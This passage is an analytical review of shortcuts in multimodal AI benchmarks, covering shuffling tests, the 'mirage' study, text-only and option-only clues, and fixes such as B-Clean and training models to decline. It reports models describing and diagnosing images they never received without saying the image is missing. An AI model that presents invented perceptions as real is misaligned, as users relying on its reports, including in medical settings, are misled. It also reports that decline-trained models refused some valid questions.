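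CharXiv tests reading a chart separately from reasoning about it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) took 2,323 charts from scientific preprints and wrote four descriptive questions and one reasoning question for each. The descriptive questions ask about details such as axis labels, and one of the four can't be answered from the chart. The reasoning questions require comparing or estimating values, but not specialist knowledge or the caption. At release, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions and 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly. People scored 92.1% and 80.5%, so GPT-4o trailed them by more on reasoning.

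### Shuffling the inputs of 23 benchmarks

All these filters check whether a model can do without the image. Hardly anyone had checked whether it can do without the question. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, tested both on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, using four conditions:

1. **Normal:** the model receives the right image and question.
2. **Text only:** the question is right, but the image comes from another item.
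3. **Image only:** the image is right, but the question comes from another item. The original answer options stay in place.
4. **Random:** both the image and the question come from other items.

If the text-only score is above the random score, the text alone carries some information about the answer. Comparing the image-only score with the random score shows whether the image and the options carry some as well.

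Madaan and colleagues preferred shuffling images and questions to leaving them blank, because models rarely see blank inputs in training and may react to them unpredictably. After shuffling, each image and question is still ordinary, but the two no longer belong together.

The main results come from a majority vote among three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters, all from the Cambrian-1 family released in 2024. These are some of the scores:

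| Benchmark | Normal | Text only | Image only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench (general abilities) | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 16% | 18% | 14% |
| MMStar | 50% | 23% | 34% | 24% |
| COCO (objects in photos) | 80% | 26% | 28% | 26% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

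On MMBench, the models scored 72% when given the wrong question. As in the second map question, often only one option fits the picture. MMStar's filter worked as intended, since the text-only score is no better than random, but the image-only score is 10 points higher. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have often produced image shortcuts instead. But the filters may only have left existing image shortcuts in place, because no one was looking for them.

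Only four benchmarks, MME, POPE, COCO and V*, depended solely on the combination of image and text. In MME and POPE, this follows from the design. Each image comes with questions whose answer is "yes" and others whose answer is "no", so a model that ignores the question can't do better than chance.

The case for the other two, COCO and V*, is weaker. COCO's average combines two opposite effects that roughly cancel out. On questions about the relative positions of objects, the text-only score was 54%, well above the random score of 32%. On counting questions it was 4%, far below the random score of 22%, presumably because the models counted the objects in the wrong photo. A figure in the same paper lists V*, which tests small details in large images, among the benchmarks with both text and image shortcuts.

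The counting result also shows a drawback of shuffling. A wrong image can mislead a model, whereas a blank one only removes information. If the third map question came with a map of Kansas, a good model would answer "Topeka" and be wrong every time, even though it would have a 50% chance of being right from the text alone. Shuffling can therefore understate how well a model could do using only the text.

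### What the study implies for frontier models

How much a benchmark depends on each input varies partly with the model. On MMMU, the 8B model scored 35% from text alone and the 34B model scored 42%, probably because the larger model knew more. Frontier models know far more than either and can answer many image questions without the image. The finding that a benchmark has shortcuts therefore probably holds for them too, but the percentages probably don't. The study provides little evidence either way for MMMU-Pro, because results from models that score 25% can't show how other models reach 89%.

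The results for MME and POPE are safer to generalise, because the balanced answers limit the score of any model that uses only the image, however capable, unless it has memorised the answers.

Madaan and colleagues ask whether rising scores reflect better use of both inputs or better use of shortcuts. Their tests of newer small models suggest that the answer depends on the benchmark. Between Cambrian-1 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B, released in late 2025, the normal score on MMStar rose from 46% to 64%, while the text-only and image-only scores rose by only a point or two. Almost all of that gain came from using the image and question together. On the Chinese version of MMBench, the normal score rose by 12 points and the image-only score by 7, so shortcuts may explain much more of the improvement there.

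Shuffling may also work less well on newer models. With both inputs wrong, Qwen3-VL scored only 8% on MMMU, compared with about 22% for random guessing. It probably often declined to pick an option because nothing fitted, which is sensible but makes the random score a poor baseline.

Stronger models don't always decline to answer mismatched questions. Madaan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a few of these, with "none" as an option. One question asked about the air temperature on a cold, rainy day, but the options were tastes. Both models chose "sour" to match the picture, and one model's output described the question as "a distraction". These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

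### Should a good item be unanswerable from either part alone?

A question that can be answered from the image alone or the text alone is no evidence that a model can combine the two. Researchers often test for this by checking whether the score stays at chance when either part is removed, but this check is too strict. The third map question fails it because each part alone gives a 50% chance of success, even though being sure of the answer requires both.

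Experts routinely use prior knowledge, which further complicates the premise. In a diagram of a finite automaton, a simple model of a computer, a double circle marks an accepting state. GPT-4V detected the double circles in one MMMU question but lacked the knowledge to interpret them. MMMU is meant to test such knowledge, among other things, and here the knowledge is useless without the picture. In the Grange question, by contrast, someone with the right knowledge can answer without the picture. CharXiv is not meant to measure specialist knowledge, so a reasoning question that required it would be flawed.

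One way to tell the two uses of knowledge apart is to change the image so that the correct answer changes. If the viral infection diagram were relabelled so that A marked the last stage, a model that relied on the usual order instead of interpreting the diagram would keep its old answer. No change to the cartoon would alter the answer about the Grange, so that question can be answered without the image.

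In other cases, knowledge makes an answer likely without settling it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 chest scans, each with a short patient history, and the disease that the history makes most likely is the right diagnosis in 60 of them. A text-only model could score 60% by always choosing that disease. This doesn't make the items defective, because a radiologist should use both the history and the scan.

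Filtering out every question that a text-only model gets right would damage this test, because it would remove the 60 typical patients and leave only the 40 whose history suggests the wrong disease. A radiologist who gave the history its proper weight might then do worse than one who ignored it. Real filters are less thorough, but they also shift a test towards cases where ordinary expectations fail.

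Benchmark makers can avoid this by varying the inputs instead of deleting items. They could attach the same history to scans of different diseases, pair the same scan with different questions, and give credit only when a model gets the whole set right, as pair accuracy does for claims. A model that relied on the history alone would then fail every set. But the mix of diseases would no longer match the one in a clinic, so the score would be less useful for predicting how often the model is right there.

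## Correct answers given without the image

Madaan and colleagues ran their shuffling tests mainly on small models, which have too little knowledge to show how much a frontier model could answer from text alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study published in March, tested frontier models by removing the images and leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. The responses usually didn't mention that the images were missing. The models described images they had not received, and they often still chose the right answer.

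The researchers call this the mirage effect. The model responds as if it had received an input that was never provided, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it adds false details to a real input.

### Phantom-0

Phantom-0 has 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories. An example is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question without an image or further instructions. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

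Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages on more than 60% of the questions on average. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When asked to identify the tissue on the same nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both gave supporting details.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and its answers leaned towards serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. But they told the model in the prompt that an image was attached. The same statement sharply raised mirage rates on Phantom-0, so the model would probably invent fewer diagnoses without it.

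Phantom-0 measures whether a model notices that an image is missing, not how well it reads an image it receives. Noticing a missing image matters when an upload fails.

### Six benchmarks without their images

For the main experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without images. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover general subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME use videos. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and MedXpertQA-MM has difficult medical questions with five options. *MicroVQA* (2025) has 1,042 questions about microscope images, and an expert took 30 to 40 minutes to write each question.

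Both conditions used the same prompts, which instructed the model to answer from the image. On the multiple-choice tests, the prompts required it to select an option, which discouraged it from declining to answer. They also named the benchmark, which in a separate test was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

The study's main measure, the mirage score, is a model's accuracy without the image divided by its accuracy with the image. On average across the six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were withheld. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

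Asadi and colleagues conclude that a high score on an image benchmark does not reliably indicate visual understanding. Their argument has three premises:

1. Models keep most of their accuracy when the images are gone.
2. The text of a benchmark can contain enough clues for a model to beat experts without seeing anything.
3. A model may use the same clues when it does have the image, and neither its score nor its written reasoning reveals whether it did.

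### How much accuracy is left after subtracting chance?

Lucky guesses raise the mirage score. Suppose a model gets 75% on yes-or-no questions with the image and about 50% without it by guessing at random. It keeps about 67% of its accuracy even though it used no information from the text.

Asadi and colleagues give exact counts of correct answers without the image for three models on three benchmarks, which makes a correction possible. Chance is 25% on the four-option MMMU-Pro and 20% on MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA it is about 22%, according to the random baseline in *MicroVQA++* (2025), a related dataset. The last two columns are in percentage points.

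| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Without images, minus chance | Added by images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 22.9 | 28.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 19.6 | 36.4 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 29.2 | 16.7 |
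| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 17.9 | 39.9 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.9 | 18.6 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 10.1 | 36.7 |

The paper states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that images added. This holds for GPT-5.1's raw scores on MMMU-Pro, where it answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images, and images added 28.1 points. But guessing would account for 25 of the 47.9 points, and the remaining 22.9 are fewer than the 28.1 that images added. GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its above-chance accuracy without images (22.9 of 51.0 points), compared with a mirage score of 63%.

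Gemini 3 Pro also gained more from the images than from the text on all three benchmarks. On two of them, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, the paper's statement does not hold even before the correction. The counts may come from different runs than the paper's charts.

The first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Text contributed more than images in five of the nine cases and less in four. Still, every no-image score is at least 10 points above chance, far more than sampling error could explain. MMMU-Pro tried to remove questions answerable from text, but used much weaker models to find them.

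On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with images and the worst without them. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't come from guessing better from the text, although it may have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.

### The text-only model that beat radiologists

*ReXVQA* (2025) is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. Qwen2.5 is a small 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images and came out about nine months before the benchmark. On held-out test questions, the fine-tuned model beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

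This is strong evidence for the second premise, since the model had only text to work with. The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds, because the readers in *ReXVQA* were three radiology residents, who are still in training, and they judged a sample of 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.27%. Unlike the residents, the model had also practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way, so the result doesn't show how many of these clues a model could use without that practice.

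The result also depends on how the questions were written. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked whether a given finding was present in an X-ray, using the same wording for patients with and without it. A text-only model can't tell these cases apart, however much it is trained. The more accurate of the two text-only models they tested, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 49.5%, which is chance. On another set, in which every finding was present, the same model scored 91.8% by nearly always answering "yes", 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, which was given the X-rays.

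On a balanced set of 200 cases, two board-certified radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

### Does a model that can do without the image ignore it?

The third premise is about what models do when they have the image, so removing the image can't show whether it is true. A model may answer correctly without the image and still use it when it is provided.

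*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 questions with images from Japanese licensing exams for health professions, first with the images and then without them. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models got 22% to 28% of the questions right only with the image, and fewer than 6% right only without it. Models built for medicine gained almost nothing from the images overall.

How much images helped depended heavily on the type of question. For proprietary models, images added 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 on the public health nurses' exam. The physicians' questions often describe the patient in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis. Most images in the nurses' exam are charts and tables, and the text doesn't repeat their contents.

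A model that answers a question correctly both with and without the image may or may not be using the image when it has it. To test this, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. A model that relies on the image should change its answer. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers, compared with 22% when the correct answer was the same for both patients. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question.

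Their results also show that a model can be able to answer correctly without an image and still use the image when it has one. With no X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64% of its originally correct answers. If it had ignored the X-ray in all those cases, swapping the image could have changed at most the other 36%, but it changed 48%. So at least 12% of its originally correct answers depended on the image when it was present, even though the model could also give them without it.

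Even so, the models that used the X-rays kept about half of their correct answers when the new image contradicted them. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports that text influenced answers more than images did. Misleading text lowered accuracy to between 17% and 34%, below chance for every model, while replacing the image made little difference for most of them. With the image alone, GPT-5 scored 67% and Gemini 3 Pro 68%, where guessing would get 50%. Both models could evidently get some information from the images, but they relied on the text when the two conflicted.

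The third premise therefore holds, and so does the paper's conclusion that two models can have similar scores while using the image to very different degrees. It doesn't follow that frontier models don't understand images. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, or that all high benchmark scores are invalid. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went much further in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, citing the study as a reason to think that many jobs requiring visual understanding "probably aren't vulnerable until entirely new techniques are developed".

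Tests that models fail even when given the image are better evidence for a view like his. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 items on tasks such as counting the regions in a picture. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved nine of them with the image and two without it. People averaged 96.1%.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it for a best guess. Accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, 23 had lower scores with this instruction, 5 had higher scores and 2 were unchanged. If the instruction had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

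The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when it treats the image as missing, and that when it responds as though the image is there, it also draws on patterns it has learned about how such questions tend to be answered.

That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. The instruction contradicts the rest of the prompt, which still tells the model to answer from the image. It may also lead the model to decline some questions, as Xun and colleagues found GPT-5 models sometimes do when an image is missing. The experiment covers only one model and one wording, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference. Whatever the mechanism, benchmark makers who look for text-only shortcuts by telling a model to guess will probably miss some of them.

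### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that need the image. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one of the models got right, and the models answer the rest with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA.

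Most of that could happen by luck. A random guesser gets a four-option question wrong with probability 0.75, so three independent guessers all get it wrong with probability 0.75³ = 0.42. The filter would therefore remove 58% of MMMU-Pro even if its text contained no clues. With ten guessers it would remove 94%.

After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 22% expected from guessing. This happened because B-Clean keeps only questions that the models, including GPT-5.1, answered incorrectly without the image, so GPT-5.1 is wrong again wherever the image doesn't change its answer. A model that ignored images and always repeated its earlier answers would score 0% on the filtered set, so neither 22% nor the original 61.5% is a fair comparison for the 15.4%.

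B-Clean also discards many questions that GPT-5.1 needed the image to answer. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, but B-Clean kept only 37 of them in its final 240 and removed the other 604. GPT-5.1 answered only 456 questions correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of the removed questions right only with the image. B-Clean dropped these because one of the Gemini models had picked the right option without the image.

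The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that shortcuts had distorted the original rankings. But both new leads are within sampling error. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 moved ahead by two points on 514 questions.

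Asadi and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They warn against treating B-Clean scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering. They also note that some questions with shortcuts may remain, and that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is bad. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order, would reduce the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses. Another option is to keep all the questions and report the four outcomes separately, as Xun and colleagues do.

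### Detecting mirages

Later work has looked for signs of this behaviour inside models. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of two open models as they answered questions with images. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether an answer was "mirage-like", meaning that the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers rephrased each question several times and looked for cases where the rewording alone changed the label.

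On VQA-RAD, the best linear probes of the models' main layers were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other. A classifier using only the response text scored 62% and 59%. Probes that also used activations from a run without the image reached 97% and 96%, but the labels came from comparing the runs with and without the image, so these high scores are less surprising.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like an internal picture, and in the other it answers from the text without using its visual representations. They call this a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. Their labels have the same weakness as the third premise, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still use the image when it has one.

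Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, check the input instead. Their method uses CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a common form, to compare the question with small patches of the image at each of CLIP's layers. It blocks the answer if the similarity is too low in the later layers. They tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, an unrelated image or a black image.

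With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the questions with an invalid image, and GPT-5.4 answered about 97%. The paper reports 57.3% and 72.6% because it divides by all questions, including the quarter with valid images. Asking the models to classify the image before answering reduced these rates to about 15% and 24%. The CLIP check let through 10% of invalid images, but its overall accuracy of 83.5% implies it may have rejected up to 36% of the valid ones. On ReXVQA, the check was no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another patient's.

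### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a paper from October, argue that ordinary training permits mirages. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average training loss a model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both inputs are known. A model that ignores the image can at best reach H(A | Q). The penalty for ignoring the image is the difference:

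H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Ignoring the image raises a model's average training loss by the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the text gives no hint, ignoring the image adds 1 bit of loss per question. If the text already makes one answer 95% likely, it adds only 0.29 bits, so training does much less to discourage ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns how to handle them.

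Their method first trains the part of the model that connects images to text, so that it can distinguish a question's own image from wrong ones. It then trains the model on each question with four different images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one. The model learns to answer when given the right image and to decline otherwise.

The researchers trained ten open models this way, some more than once with different random seeds, for 15 runs in total. The models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of questions with invalid images before training, and on 3% to 18% afterwards. These rates are probably too high, because the AI judge flagged more mirages than human annotators did, but the improvement is large in every run.

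Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one remained the hardest to detect. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% on black images but only from 38% to 24% on these similar images. The model also declined 15% of questions with valid images, up from 3%. InternVL3-8B, in its run with the lowest mirage rate, declined 44% of questions with valid images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

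Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the explanation. Fine-tuning on valid images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding black images to the training data eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate at 92% on wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help much either; the rate was still 77%.

Learning to decline did not make the models better at reading valid images. On MMStar, the trained model's mirage rate fell from 38% to 5%, but its accuracy with the right image stayed at about 57%. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes a training method aimed at that problem. The method contrasts medical images that look alike but have different labels, so that a model has to use the images to tell them apart.

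## Clues in the wording of questions and answer options

The text-only model that outscored radiology residents on chest X-ray questions can only have used clues in the wording. Such a clue is a shortcut if relying on it alone gives better-than-chance accuracy and bypasses the ability that the item should test. Let Y be the correct answer and Z the clue. The best guesser who knows only Z always picks the most likely answer given Z and is right with probability E[max_y P(Y = y | Z)]. The clue gives better-than-chance accuracy if this probability exceeds the chance level. Whether it bypasses the ability being tested depends on what the benchmark is for, so no formula can settle that.

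*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of medical image questions, applies a similar definition to each question separately. An arrow drawn on a scan may give away the answer to one question, while another question may be about whatever the arrow points to.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides shortcuts in image and video tests into two kinds. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what a model learned in pretraining. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without a picture because most refrigerators are about the same height. Statistical shortcuts come from regularities in the test itself. In VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, "2" is the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions. Some questions in CV-Bench, which uses still images, ask which of two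 objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while bookcases are not the closer object in any of their 42 questions.

Knowing how tall refrigerators usually are is useful outside a test, but a habit of answering "2" helps only on tests with the same skew toward that answer. A model can pick up that habit without seeing the test. VSI-Bench's questions come from templates, and Brown and colleagues used the same templates to generate 10,000 training questions about other scenes. Fine-tuning LLaVA-Video-7B on them raised its VSI-Bench score by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement may not have depended on the videos. *Beyond 3D VQAs*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar problem in which models tuned on data resembling VSI-Bench gained up to 14.2 points on that benchmark but lost up to 7.7 on other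 spatial tests.

### Training on the test to find its clues

Withholding the images shows which questions a model can already answer without them, but not what it could learn from the test's regularities. Brown and colleagues' stress test measures the second quantity:

1. Split the test questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds. The model never receives an image or video.
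3. Score the model on the fifth fold. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. On numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's number is.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the held-out one, then average the scores.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any fine-tuning.

Suppose a question asks whether some books or a lamp is closer to the camera, and the answer is the books. Before training, the model gives each option a 50% probability. After training on other questions from the same test, in which books were nearly always closer, it gives the books 90%. The gain of 40 percentage points comes entirely from that pattern in the test's answers.

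The table shows the results, along with GPT-4o's accuracy without images on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's scores are not directly comparable with the others because they are based on counts of correct answers rather than average probabilities.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% |
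| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

GPT-4o answered more than half of the MMMU questions without their images, but training on other MMMU questions barely helped Qwen2-7B. The clues in MMMU therefore seem to depend mostly on knowledge. On VSI-Bench, GPT-4o did fairly badly without the videos, but the patterns in the questions are easy to learn. A test can therefore look safe if researchers only withhold the images or videos and don't also train a model on its questions. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training raised its VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and its MMStar score by only 5.4.

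Designers can remedy counting questions by balancing the answers, but this won't stop a model from using its knowledge of history or biology when the wording of an MMMU question reveals which facts are relevant.

The MMMU result is less certain than the VSI-Bench result. Qwen2-7B had only about a sixth as many MMMU questions to learn from, and counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities gives a gain of 5.4 points. A stronger model might also find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. In VSI-Bench, random folds can put questions about the same room into both the training and the held-out data, but keeping each room's questions together lowered the gain only to 17.0 points.

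Spatial benchmarks still differ widely in how much their text alone helps a model answer correctly. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 only the questions and options from samples of 12 other spatial benchmarks. The model's accuracy ranged from 2 points below random guessing to 42 points above it.

### Deleting the most predictable questions

The stress test also scores each question separately, so designers can find the ones that a text-only model predicts best. Brown and colleagues' pruning algorithm deletes these in batches:

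1. Score every remaining question without using the images.
2. Stop if no score is above a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, delete the questions with the highest scores, up to the batch size.
4. Return to the first step, unless the number of deletions has reached a preset limit.

The algorithm rescores the remaining questions after each batch is deleted because deletions change which answers are predictable. If designers delete enough counting questions with the answer "2", the best guess may become "3".

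Deleting questions can change a model's scores whatever the reason for choosing them. Brown and colleagues therefore compared each pruned test with versions from which they had deleted the same number of questions at random. They measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the videos, which should widen if pruning removes shortcuts. These are the results for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B:

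| Version of VSI-Bench | Share deleted | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random deletion | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Algorithm, run within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters (VSI-Bench-Debiased) | 54% | 16.7 |

The algorithm did better than chance but worse than filters the researchers wrote by hand. A lighter version, which deleted 19.5% of the questions and ignored their type, left the gap at 12.4. On MMMU, deleting 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random deletions. This is expected if MMMU has few learnable patterns, but the check is weak because the same model's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

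VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version made with the hand-written filters, has 2,362 questions. The fine-tuned model scored 32.0 on it without videos, down from 44.7 on the original, and 48.7 with videos, down from 57.1. One filter deletes objects whose size is close to the average for their category, which makes guessing harder but leaves a test with unusually many odd-sized objects. The filters also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the debiased version tests a different mix of skills from the original.

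Later researchers have used the debiased version to check their own models. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its model scored 63.3 on the original and 57.0 on the debiased version, and presents the small drop as evidence of real spatial understanding. The model's score without the videos would be more direct evidence.

### Guessing from the options alone

Researchers can look for clues in the answer options by withholding the question as well as the image. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra options to bring the number to ten. After correcting for chance, the scores are 0.19 for MMLU and 0.34 for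 MMLU-Pro. The extra options were meant to make guessing harder, but the model could apparently tell many of them from the correct answers.

Other repairs have had similar side effects. Chandak and colleagues' method scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce HellaSwag's flaws. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) also found that some of MMLU-Pro's new options were implausible and others were correct.

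Chandak and colleagues report 51% on MMMU-Pro without the question or the image, which seems inconsistent with the stress test's result for MMMU. The options that GPT-4o wrote for MMMU-Pro may explain part of the difference. Duplicates may also contribute, because the researchers pooled MMMU-Pro's standard version with the one that places the question inside the image, and both contain the same questions. Unless the split kept both copies of each question together, about half of the held-out questions had a copy in the training half. A model that memorized 90% of those answers and guessed on all the other questions would score about 51%.

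A correct answer given without seeing the question isn't always a sign of a flaw. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a grade-school science test. The researchers read samples of the reasoning from three of the models and found that they often tried to work out the missing question. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right, compared with 9% when it was wrong.

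In an example from *BenchMarker*, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because the list suggests a question about recycling. *BenchMarker*'s shortcut detector flags an item only if models answer it correctly without the question and also guess the question wrong. This rule is reasonable for a test of science knowledge, because guessing the question takes some of that knowledge. But on an image benchmark, a model that guesses the question correctly has still answered without looking at the image.

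### One question from detection to retest

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger show how to find and repair a clue in an ARC question. The question is which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine. Its written reasoning was that the other three belong in a kitchen, which is unrelated to chemistry.

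To repair the question, the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove. A stove also belongs in a kitchen, and it is still the right answer because burning gas releases heat. When they gave Gemini the new options without the question, it wrongly chose the glass bottle, this time giving as its reason that the other three all had to do with heating or preserving.

One wrong answer is weak evidence that the repair worked, since a random guess would be wrong three times in four. Gemini still picked the odd one out, so the repair may have only moved the clue to a wrong option. A fuller retest would repeat the question many times with the options in different orders, and check that models given the whole question choose the gas stove.

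### Changing one clue at a time

Wang and colleagues made such repairs on a larger scale. They collected 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets and tested 13 configurations of open models with different parts of the input:

| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

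Random guessing would get about 22%. Text-only accuracy is high partly because many questions include a patient's history.

Removing part of the input in this way is called ablation. It shows how well models can do without that part but, like the Mirage results, not how they answer with the full input. It also removes many possible clues at once. To isolate single clues, Wang and colleagues used matched edits. GPT-5.4 reworded some of a question's options, usually wrong ones, while keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Seventeen model configurations then answered the original and edited versions 20 times each, with the image and question included.

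| Clue | Typical edit | Pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Wrong options contain absolute words such as "always" or "only" | Replace the absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 points |
| Only the correct option has a phrase about, say, location or direction | Give wrong options a similar form | 101 | −4.77 points |

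The drops are stronger evidence than the ablations because the models had the full input both times, and only the wording of the options differed. They show that the wording affects answers even when the image is available.

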